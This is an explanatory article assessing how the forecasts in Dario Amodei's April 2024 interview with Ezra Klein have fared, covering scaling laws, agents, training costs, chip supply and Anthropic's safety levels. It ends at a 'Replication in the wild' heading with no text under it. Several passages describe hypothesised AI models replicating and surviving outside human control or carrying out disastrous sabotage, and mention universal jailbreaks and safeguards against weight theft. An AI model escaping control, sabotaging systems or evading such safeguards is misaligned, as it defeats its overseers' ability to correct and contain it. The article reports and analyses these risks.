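# "What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?": the April 2024 Ezra Klein interview and how its forecasts have fared

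## What did Amodei say, and how was it received?

On 12 April 2024 The New York Times published The Ezra Klein Show's *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?*, a podcast interview with Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a San Francisco company that builds large AI models. Amodei had led the team behind the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, before leaving to co-found Anthropic with his sister, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic had raised $7.3 billion in the year before the interview, according to *The Future of AI Is Coming Faster Than You Think*, an A.Team company newsletter that discussed the episode. It had also just released Claude 3. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten billion dollars* called the largest version, Claude 3 Opus, the first model to take the lead from OpenAI's GPT-4.

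Klein came to the subject from political journalism. 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Klein AI and DC*, an earlier interview on AI policy, traces his career from blogging in the mid-2000s, through The American Prospect and The Washington Post, to founding the news site Vox in 2014 and moving to the Times in 2020. Klein was struck that people who build AI, according to the notes to The Ezra Klein Show, talk about things that sound like distant science fiction as if they were about two years off. He opened the episode by asking whether Amodei is right, and what happens if he is.

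### What grows exponentially

Amodei's case begins with scaling laws, measured patterns in which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as computing power, data and model size grow. Klein told listeners that more computing power and data make AI systems more powerful, that the relationship is predictable, and that it is exponential. The episode notes repeat the last point, describing how the AI at OpenAI "got better exponentially" with more data, on a curve like a hockey stick. The first two claims have good support, but calling the relationship exponential misdescribes the mathematics.

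The measurements come from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a paper with ten authors, of whom Amodei was one. They trained a long series of language models. The smallest had 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the largest 1.5 billion. The training text, between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, or word fragments, came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. For each model they recorded the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token in text it has not seen before. Formally, it is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a perfect predictor would score zero. Across eight orders of magnitude of compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training, the loss followed a simple curve:

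$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is the compute, and *C_c* is a constant that depends on the method of splitting text into tokens. The formula assumes plenty of data and a model of the best size for the amount of compute. Curves of the same form relate the loss to the number of parameters (exponent 0.076) and to the amount of data (exponent 0.095).

With an exponent of only 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A hundred times the compute cuts it by 21%, and halving it takes 2^20, or about a million, times the compute. This curve is a power law, so each equal proportional improvement requires multiplying the compute by the same factor, and each step takes far more compute than the one before. In an exponential relation, adding the same amount of compute each time would be enough. Kaplan and colleagues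 write of "diminishing returns with increasing scale".

The input grows exponentially over time because companies keep multiplying what they spend and because chips improve. If compute grows by a factor *g* every year, then after *t* years the loss has shrunk to *g*^(−0.05*t*) of its starting value. With tenfold growth a year, the loss drops by 11% every year while that growth lasts. Amodei's "exponential" is best read as steady multiplicative growth over time in what goes into the models and, he believes, in what they can do.

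If capability rose exponentially with inputs, a modest budget would be enough for runaway progress. Under a power law, developers have to keep multiplying their budgets, so Amodei's predictions about money and chips matter as much as his predictions about what models will do. He expected the price of training a leading model to rise from around $100 million to as much as $10 billion. If compute prices stayed constant, that hundredfold increase would lower the loss by 21% on the 2020 curve. Training data has to keep growing too. A.Team repeated the claim that the scaling laws imply exponential growth in capability, but noted that some researchers expected data to run out within a couple of years.

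Klein's hockey stick may still be a fair picture of abilities, though not of loss. Text is never wholly predictable, so the loss has a floor above zero. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that the distance to that floor is more meaningful than the loss itself, since even a small reduction in it could mean a large gain in quality. They also warn that smooth improvement in loss can conceal what look like sudden changes in ability, much as steady economic growth can conceal the inventions behind it. But they left open whether a lower loss would improve performance on useful tasks, and their 2020 equations cannot establish that abilities rise exponentially over time.

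### Why he trusted the curve

No accepted theory explains why the curve has this shape. Kaplan and colleagues admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their laws, which made it difficult to know when to trust them. They were sure that the trends must level off eventually, and guessed that this might happen at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, give or take a factor of ten. Later researchers found similar curves for images, video and mathematics. Five years after Kaplan's paper, *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still described the reason for the curve's shape as a fundamental question that "remains unclear".

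Amodei expected the trend to continue because it had continued so far. Klein said in the introduction that scaling laws are observations and that they cover a few years. In an interview later in 2024, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Amodei acknowledged that "we have nothing but inductive inference" to suggest that the next two years will resemble the last ten. He added that he had seen the same thing happen often enough to believe it.

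A short record is weak evidence about the distant future, but somewhat better evidence about the next year or two, the period most of his forecasts covered. The numbers in the scaling laws are also less certain than the word "law" suggests. The "Chinchilla" paper, an influential 2022 revision of the laws, described how to divide a budget between model size and data. Within a week of the episode, researchers reported that the paper had calculated its curve incorrectly, and one of its lead authors acknowledged a bug in the code. The error concerned the constants and did not cast doubt on the existence of a trend.

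Amodei's other main idea in the interview is that the technology improves along a smooth curve while public awareness of it moves in jumps. For a long time few people notice anything, and then a product crosses some threshold of usefulness and everyone reacts at once. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is the obvious example. On this view, neither a quiet spell in the news nor an uproar shows that the pace of progress has changed.

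Amodei still held to this in his 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. In a passage that Lockwood quotes, he writes that the public swings every few months between declaring that AI has hit a wall and declaring that everything has changed, while behind the swings there is "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities". Lockwood objects that calling progress jagged close up but smooth from a distance reinterprets the scaling laws to preserve them, as others did with Moore's law, the old rule about the doubling of transistors on a chip. His objection has some force, because a trend that only needs to be smooth from far enough away is very hard to refute.

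Amodei attached dates to a good number of his forecasts in the interview, which makes them easier to refute. He probably did so partly because he dislikes the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that matches people at most mental work). If AI improves along a smooth curve, no single point marks the arrival of "general" intelligence, so a date for it would mean little. He gave dates for narrower developments instead.

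### The forecasts and their dates

The months and years in the table run from the day of publication. In the table, an agent is an AI system that carries out a chain of actions, such as writing and testing code or using websites, rather than only answering questions. AI Safety Levels (ASLs) are the numbered grades of danger in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy from September 2023. Anthropic placed the models of early 2024 at ASL-2.

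| Forecast | What Amodei said in April 2024 | Calendar window |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that act for a user | 3 to 18 months | July 2024 to October 2025 |
| Agents that do so well | 3 to 24 months | July 2024 to April 2026 |
| Training cost, models already on the market | About $100 million, within a factor of two or three | April 2024 |
| Training cost, models then in training | Closer to $1 billion | Release in late 2024 or early 2025 |
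| Training cost, the models after those | $5 billion or $10 billion | 2025 and 2026 |
| ASL-3: much higher risk of catastrophic misuse | "This year or next year" | 2024 or 2025 |
| ASL-4: help to hostile states, and near-independence of human control | "Anywhere from 2025 to 2028" | 2025 to 2028 |
| A crunch in chips and energy | From about 2026 | 2026 onwards |
| AI systems like those of science fiction | Two to five years (*Klein's paraphrase*) | April 2026 to April 2029 |

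The phrase in the last row comes from Klein's introduction. Amodei may well have agreed with it, but he did not say it in the interview, and it is unclear what would count as a science-fiction system.

Amodei hedged most of the other rows. For instance, he said ASL-3 "could easily happen" in 2024 or 2025, which is weaker than predicting that it would. The ranges are also wide. The forecasts for agents that work at all and agents that work well both start at three months, so both could have arrived at the same time, and the ASL-4 window covers four calendar years. The cost figures are the firmest, because he was describing models that companies had already started to train. The dates still sounded close to Klein, who responded to the one for ASL-3 with "Oh, Jesus Christ". Amodei replied that he was a believer in exponentials.

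### From "2025 to 2028" to "by next year"

The episode drew little written response, and much of it concerned one sentence. In defining ASL-4, a future level of danger, Amodei said that on various measures such models would be "pretty close to being able to replicate and survive in the wild", meaning they could almost copy themselves and keep running without human help. When Klein asked for a date, Amodei said 2025 to 2028.

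Futurism, a technology news site, combined the two statements in its headline, reporting that models could manage this kind of independent survival "by next year". The headline gave only the first year of a four-year range, and it described models as having the ability rather than being close to it. Because it kept the word "could", it is not quite false, but a reader would hardly guess that 2028 fitted the forecast just as well. The article itself gave the full range. This Week Health's *Anthropic CEO Says That by Next Year, AI Models Could Be Able...* repeats the headline above a short summary with the dates 2025 to 2028, which makes the contradiction plain.

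Newsletters then repeated the headline version. In *CEO of Major AI Company Makes WILD Prediction*, Dylan Curious told subscribers that models might replicate and survive "as soon as next year". In *AI in the Wild*, neonpulse dropped the date and wrote that Amodei predicted self-sustaining AI "soon". Users on small discussion forums reposted the Futurism article mainly to mock it, and one called Amodei a liar who was boasting about the product.

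The article also prompted a question on a play-money prediction site, *By the end of 2025, will AI models, as Dario Amodei speculates*, where traders bet on whether models would reach that level of independence in time. The answer would be yes if Amodei, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta publicly claimed that models had met the condition, and no if nobody had done so by 1 January 2026. One trader wrote that they would have bet the chance down to zero if the terms had not accepted Amodei's own word. Even a clear "no" would have been little evidence about Amodei's forecast, because the answer depended on what companies announced, which may differ from what their models can do, and the question closed three years before the end of the range it was meant to test.

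Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly survey of AI news, was a more careful reader. In *AI 60 Oh the Humanity*, Mowshowitz (2024) praised Klein's preparation and called the interview excellent, though troubling. Someone had recommended it to him as "unhinged" because of Amodei's expectations about capabilities, but Mowshowitz found it "too hinged" because, in his view, Amodei understood the dangers and expected enormous changes within a few years, sooner than Mowshowitz himself did, yet discussed it all as ordinary business. He was most bothered by how often Amodei returned to the idea that nobody could stop the race, treating it as "a fact to accept" rather than chiefly as a problem to overcome. He came away substantially more convinced that Anthropic would be mostly one more entrant in that race. His criticism bears on Klein's second question rather than on the forecasts, and it matters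 because Amodei might be right.

Klein moved towards Amodei's view on the first question. In March 2025 he interviewed Ben Buchanan, who had been President Biden's adviser on AI, in an episode titled "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". Amodei dislikes the term "A.G.I." Klein reported that people in the labs and in government now expected AI that could do basically anything a person does at a computer, and do it better, within two or three years. He thought they were right, and spent much of the conversation pressing Buchanan on what the government had done to prepare.

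## Did agents, training costs and chip supply follow his forecasts?

In April 2024, when most people knew AI as a chatbot that answered questions, Amodei told Klein that models would soon also take actions, such as ordering a car or reserving a table, and that few obstacles remained. He recalled that text-only models in 2022 could give the right website for a San Francisco restaurant but couldn't open it. He thought good agents would require somewhat larger models, some work on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and ways to keep the agents' actions safe.

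### Why long tasks are hard

Amodei wanted larger models because errors compound. In the interview (*KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*), he describes a junior programmer's work as a chain of actions, such as writing a line of code, running a test, writing a new test and checking how the app looks. Such chains easily run to 20 or 30 steps. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and a single mistake ruins the task, its chance of finishing *n* steps is *p^n*.

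| Accuracy per step | Success over 30 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 21% | 14 |
| 99% | 74% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 97% | 693 |

An agent that is right 95% of the time would seem reliable in conversation, yet it fails almost four out of five tasks of this length. If its error rate falls tenfold, it can handle tasks about ten times as long. This is consistent with Amodei's view that progress is smooth but the public reacts suddenly, because a gain in accuracy that goes unnoticed in a chat can make an agent useful.

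The calculation assumes, not quite correctly, that errors are independent and that the agent never corrects itself. An agent that writes code can run it, read the error message and try again. If it fixes four out of five mistakes, its effective accuracy per step rises from 95% to 99%. But an agent that misunderstands the request at the start may get every later step wrong.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The tasks are mostly in software. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's best model at the time of the interview, had a horizon of about four and a half minutes. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, were between 12 and 14.5 hours, with a wide margin of error. The horizon doubled about every three months between those two models.

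However, Opus 4.6's horizon at 80% success was only about an hour. If errors occurred independently at a constant rate, it would be about a third of the 50% horizon, or about four hours. Part of this gap may come from the curve that METR fits to its data. But the gap also suggests that tasks of the same length vary greatly in difficulty, so a model can fail at some short tasks and still finish some very long ones.

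### When the agents came

Amodei expected agents that could act for a user to arrive within 3 to 18 months. In October 2024, six months after the interview, Anthropic released a test version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer by looking at the screen and moving the cursor. It completed about 15% of OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, while people complete over 70%. In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could book tables and order groceries through websites but handed control back to the user for passwords and payments. The forecast came true early in its window, though the agents were weak. Amodei had allowed for that by saying that they would come "with increasing levels of ability".

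Amodei predicted that agents would work well in 3 to 24 months. He guessed that they needed one to four more generations of models, and that each generation would take four to eight months. Those guesses multiply to 4 to 32 months, which would move his latest date from April 2026 to December 2026. For programming, his forecast largely held even by the April date. In METR's tests, Opus 4.6 completed half of the tasks that take a person a working day. A model that can do this can do much of a junior programmer's work, although someone still has to check the results.

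Klein had asked about agents for programming and for party planning. His programming example was Devin, an agent that was supposed to build a whole website on request. He also wanted an agent to plan a birthday party in Brooklyn for his son, who was turning five and loved dragons. It would suggest options, then order the cake, reserve the room and send the invitations. He suspected that the party would be harder, because code either runs or fails, whereas planning a party requires knowing the child, the guests, the prices and how much stress a parent can bear. Amodei agreed that coding agents would advance "substantially faster". He added that the party also requires more trust, since the agent would be calling strangers and sharing private information.

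Later evidence supports his forecasts on code. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of lines of code within three to six months. In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told Patel that this had happened at Anthropic and at many of its customers, but he called it "a very weak criterion". Patel pressed him on the difference between lines and productivity, noting that compilers, which translate code for machines, already write all the lines a computer runs, and that he could not see a boom in new software. Amodei agreed that writing 90% of the code is a long way from doing 90% of a software engineer's work.

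Anthropic later reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–24. From this, Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) concluded that coding agents alone at least doubled a researcher's output, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

Nobody has measured party planning nearly as carefully, so the comparison between the two jobs is uneven. Tasks with checkable answers are easier both to train on and to score. Amodei told Patel that he was very sure about tasks that can be verified, but he was still less sure about tasks like writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. In 2024 he had suggested that the slower kind of agent might take three to four years, a period that ends in April 2028.

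He also told Patel, "I don't know that I would've predicted the specific direction of code." Patel had asked what had changed since their previous conversation three years earlier, before the Klein interview, so the remark doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei's prediction that coding would pull ahead. The explanation of why code would be easier had also come from Klein, and Amodei had agreed with it.

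### What a training run costs

Amodei calculated the cost of a training run by multiplying the number of chips by the time they run, since developers usually rent chips by the hour. He said the models of early 2024 cost about $100 million to train, within a factor of two or three, which agrees with outside estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks what goes into AI models, and Stanford's AI Index estimated that training cost about $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra at cloud prices. Epoch's estimates fall to around $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini Ultra if the company owns its chips and counts only their wear and the electricity.

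Amodei said the models then in training would cost closer to $1 billion. Epoch estimates that Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025 after one of the largest training runs of its time, cost about $490 million. That is about half the predicted cost and some months late, but it was not a bad forecast. Anthropic's next successful model cost far less. In a January 2025 essay on the Chinese company DeepSeek, Amodei wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train and that the training had taken place nine to twelve months earlier, around the time he spoke to Klein.

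The last step, to $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026, looks wrong for Anthropic. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, released figures showing that most of the Claude models that came out that year, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*.

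Anthropic gave no price, but a rough conversion is possible. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2024, can perform about 10^15 operations per second. In practice a training run might use 40% of that, or 4 × 10^14. The time needed for 10^26 operations is then

$$\frac{10^{26}}{4\times10^{14}\times 3600}\approx 7\times10^{7}\ \text{chip-hours}$$

At $2 per chip-hour, 70 million chip-hours cost about $140 million. A price of $3 and a utilisation of 30% would raise the estimate to about $280 million, while newer chips or lower-precision arithmetic would reduce it. Most Claude models of 2026 therefore cost about as much to train as the leading models of early 2024, or less. A $5 billion run would have cost about 36 times the $140 million estimate.

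backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's count includes reinforcement learning, so it does not leave out a large hidden stage of training. But "most" leaves room for exceptions, and in a reply Vladimir Nesov, who estimates the size of AI models from public clues, noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the line. Nesov's illustrative figure for the first version of Fable 5 was 3 × 10^26 operations, which would cost about $420 million at the same rates. For the larger model that Anthropic plans to start training in January 2027, Nesov guessed 1.5 × 10^27, or about $2.1 billion. If these figures are roughly right, even Anthropic's largest run will cost less than the $5 billion that Amodei expected by 2026.

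Other companies may have spent more. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company cannot see its competitors' figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Amodei's forecast was about the industry, so a single $5 billion run at OpenAI or Google would partly support it. Neither company has published enough to show whether it has done such a run.

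Total spending is much larger. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, most of it on experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released ones. Companies also need chips to serve their users. Amodei was plainly describing the cost of training a model, though someone who read his billions as a research budget could say they arrived early. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute, which would make it easier to separate training costs from other research spending.

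### How the models improved on smaller budgets

The 2020 curve implied that Amodei's hundredfold rise in spending would cut loss by 21%. Anthropic achieved nearly the same cut for much less money. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's figures, gives a loss of 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released by December 2026, which is a fall of 20%. The comparison is loose, because the 2020 curve came from other data and much smaller models, but it gives a rough idea of how much money better methods can save. Kaplan attributes the growth in capability mainly to algorithmic progress.

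These losses are for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and teaches the model skills such as solving science problems and writing code. As Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage. Models with almost the same loss can therefore differ widely in ability. The table uses 机器之心's figures for the loss and the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score.

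| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

The two companies measure loss on different text, so loss is comparable only between models from the same company. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models, o1 and o3, to work through a problem at length before answering. They score well above GPT-4.5, even though GPT-4.5 has a lower loss. Amodei told Klein that reinforcement learning could probably make agents work, and that forecast has held up better than his price forecasts.

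The figures fit his general theory less well. In February 2026 he told Patel that he still believed what he had written in 2017, that clever techniques matter much less than a few basic ingredients, starting with raw compute. Ten months later Kaplan, his chief science officer, credited algorithms. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Amodei's list also includes good data and a training goal that can keep scaling, and he counts reinforcement learning as such a goal. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use it.

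Some techniques also need scale to work well. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a small training run and by a factor of 4 in one that is 100,000 times larger. A company that never built large models would hardly notice such a method. Anthropic's cheap runs therefore don't show that compute no longer matters. But the link Amodei drew in 2024 between progress and the price of a single run has turned out to be much weaker than he thought.

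### Chips, memory and power

Amodei said that Anthropic had the compute it needed for 2024 and probably for 2025. He expected demand to strain the semiconductor industry from 2026 to 2028, since the industry still mostly made processors for ordinary computers and could switch to A.I. chips only at a limited pace. He predicted a "big supply crunch" in chips, data centres and energy.

The supply crunch came roughly when Amodei forecast, or slightly earlier. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in November 2025 that the company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked data centres with power. Memory became scarce around the same time. AI chips use large amounts of a special fast kind, and as manufacturers moved production towards it, ordinary memory became expensive. In December 2025 the American manufacturer Micron announced it would stop selling memory to consumers under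 its Crucial brand so it could supply larger customers. The shortage continued into 2026.

Amodei was less right about the cause, at least for his own company. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 32,000 H100 chips for three months, a small part of what the largest AI companies own. Most of the pressure on chip supply probably comes from experiments and from serving customers. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic's revenue rose from about $1 billion in 2024 to $9 or $10 billion in 2025, and serving that many paying users takes a lot of chips.

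### Drug discovery

Amodei was more cautious about medicine. He imagined biologists noticing their field moving three times as fast as before, and then ten times, but gave no date. Klein doubted that AI could do much to speed up testing in mice, monkeys and people, since software cannot produce more volunteers. Amodei answered that AI might help to recruit patients or simulate trials, but admitted that he was no expert and that his suggestions might make no sense. He said drug companies were starting with office work such as looking things up and checking results, while cheaper trials and new connections in basic biology were "maybe a small number of years off".

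That forecast is too vague to judge after 32 months. A new drug commonly takes ten years or more to reach patients, so even a large improvement in early research would not yet have increased the number of approved medicines. Klein's objection still applies, and Amodei accepted a version of it in 2026, when he listed fundamental scientific discoveries among tasks that are hard to verify.

### Has the curve stayed smooth?

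In February 2026, Amodei told Patel that the exponential had gone about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is large relative to his forecasts for agents, which ranged from three months to two years.

On an outside measure, Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024, the month of the interview, as in the two years before. Epoch's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

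Anthropic may since have sped up again. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company in 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The factor was 1.9 on the AECI (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also calls it plausible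 that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The blogger nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in a running thread, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suggests that the second jump may be the same as the first, arriving later at another company. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's jump, because they were not yet good enough. This reading would also help to explain why METR's figure is lower for the industry as a whole, since OpenAI's jump already falls partly within the earlier period. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed in late 2025, and its 80% figure refers to the acceleration now.

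METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, but readers cannot check how much weight it deserves. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

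## Did the dangers he described arrive on time?

Amodei's most alarming dates were for two levels of danger, ASL-3 (2024 or 2025) and ASL-4 (between 2025 and 2028). They are harder to check than a price or a benchmark score because Anthropic rewrote the definitions of both levels several times after the interview, and Amodei's summary already differed from the written policy.

### What the levels meant

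Anthropic (2023) modelled the levels loosely on the US government's biosafety levels, which set the precautions for handling dangerous organisms. Models with more dangerous abilities would need stricter safeguards. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that a model directly caused.

| Level | Anthropic's written policy, September 2023 | What Amodei told Klein, April 2024 |
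|---|---|---|
| ASL-2 | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but too unreliable or too easy to find elsewhere to add much risk | The level of current models |
| ASL-3 | A substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of self-replication in the laboratory | A substantially higher risk of biological or cyber misuse than with a search engine |
| ASL-4 | An early guess: AI as the main source of national security risk in some major area, self-replication in the real world, or a massive boost to a hostile AI programme | Large military gains for states, or models "pretty close" to replicating in the wild, and probably persuasion |

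Amodei's version of ASL-4 was easier to reach than the written version in one respect, since a model only had to come close to replicating itself. It was also narrower, because he did not mention AI research.

Amodei said a model might reach ASL-3 for biology if it accounted for 20% of the total risk of biological attack, or if it raised the risk by 20%, "or something like that". These tests differ slightly, since a model that accounts for 20% of the total has raised the risk by 25% (0.2/0.8). The difference hardly matters in practice, because biological attacks are so rare that nobody has a reliable figure for the risk without the model.

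### ASL-3: safeguards without a finding

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. This was 13 months after the interview and well within Amodei's window. By then Anthropic defined the threshold without a percentage, as a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them.

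Anthropic did not establish that Opus 4 could do this, and *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards as a precaution. Opus 4 had clearly beaten its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some related tasks, and some outside testers reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. That was enough to require action under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was comfortably below it. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

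The safeguards included separate AI models that read what users typed and what Claude wrote, and blocked a narrow range of answers, at first only about biological weapons. The main aim was to stop "universal jailbreaks", ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's refusals. More than 100 security controls protected the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. One control limited how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems, so that copying the large file of weights would take long enough for someone to notice.

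Nine months later, Anthropic still could not say whether the danger was real. Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high, because a written test cannot show whether a novice would succeed in a laboratory. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies took so long that stronger models were available before they ended.

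The safeguards therefore arrived when Amodei predicted, but it remains unproven that the danger did. The cyber half of his definition was dropped. The May 2025 policy listed hacking among the abilities that needed investigation but set no threshold for it, and the ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 did not address it.

### How ASL-4 lost its definition

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. It dropped that promise in March 2025, two months before it released Opus 4, on the grounds that dangerous abilities do not all develop at the same rate. A model might be excellent at hacking but mediocre at biology, so giving it a single level for both would be misleading.

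In February 2026 the company gave up on future levels. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which also withdrew its earlier commitment to pause, describes four capability thresholds:

- help for people with basic training in making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- help for expert teams in developing new and far worse ones
- AI systems that people rely on so heavily that the systems could carry out disastrous sabotage
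- AI that automates, or dramatically speeds up, research in fields such as weapons and AI itself

The company would also publish a Risk Report every three to six months, describing what its models can do, how they might cause harm and what protections are in place. Anthropic still uses the name "ASL-3" for its existing safeguards, but there is no ASL-4 for a model to reach.

Anthropic's reasons for the change are sensible, but it means nobody will ever announce that ASL-4 has arrived in the sense Amodei meant. His forecast therefore can't be scored as a whole, though each part of his definition can still be checked separately.

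### Hacking and hostile states

Amodei said the misuse risk at ASL-4 would be that countries such as North Korea, China or Russia could "greatly enhance their offensive capabilities in various military areas". The best evidence that this has begun comes from hacking.

On 7 April 2026, almost two years after the interview, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and declined to put it on general sale. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had tested five million times without detecting the flaw. The model had also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs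 most of the world's servers, to gain complete control of a machine from an ordinary user's account. It did nearly all of this without human guidance.

Anthropic gave the model to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws before attackers found them. It committed up to $100 million in free use. None of the four thresholds in its policy concerned hacking, so the company's most striking restriction on a model was not part of the scheme Amodei had described to Klein.

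Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw from writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it. The argument had treated these two skills as one. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of them tests of exploit writing, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

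The gain in finding flaws is less certain. Across 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But the partners were also spending far more on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked tool for transferring data, had already used several AI scanners on it before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

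Britain's AI Security Institute also called the model "a step up" in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, with the largest improvement on simulated attacks that require many steps. In November 2025, the institute had estimated that AI's cyber abilities doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend too, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

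Whether Mythos Preview was a leap makes little difference to Amodei's forecast. Epoch's central estimate is that the older trend would have reached the same level by about November 2026, which is still early in the window he gave.

Any "substantial advantage" from the model would be greater for smaller states than for large ones, which already employ excellent hackers. Anthropic described the model as better than all but the most skilled people, so its main value to a large state would probably be letting a few experts do the work of many. According to foxphilip, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report describes state-level actors already using AI in partly autonomous attacks. In June 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was increasing the speed, scale and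 sophistication of threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep these abilities out of the wrong hands.

The ability Amodei feared exists, at least in hacking, and it came in the second year of a four-year window. Public evidence doesn't show the geopolitical advantage, and hacking is only one of several military areas he mentioned.

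### Replication in the wild

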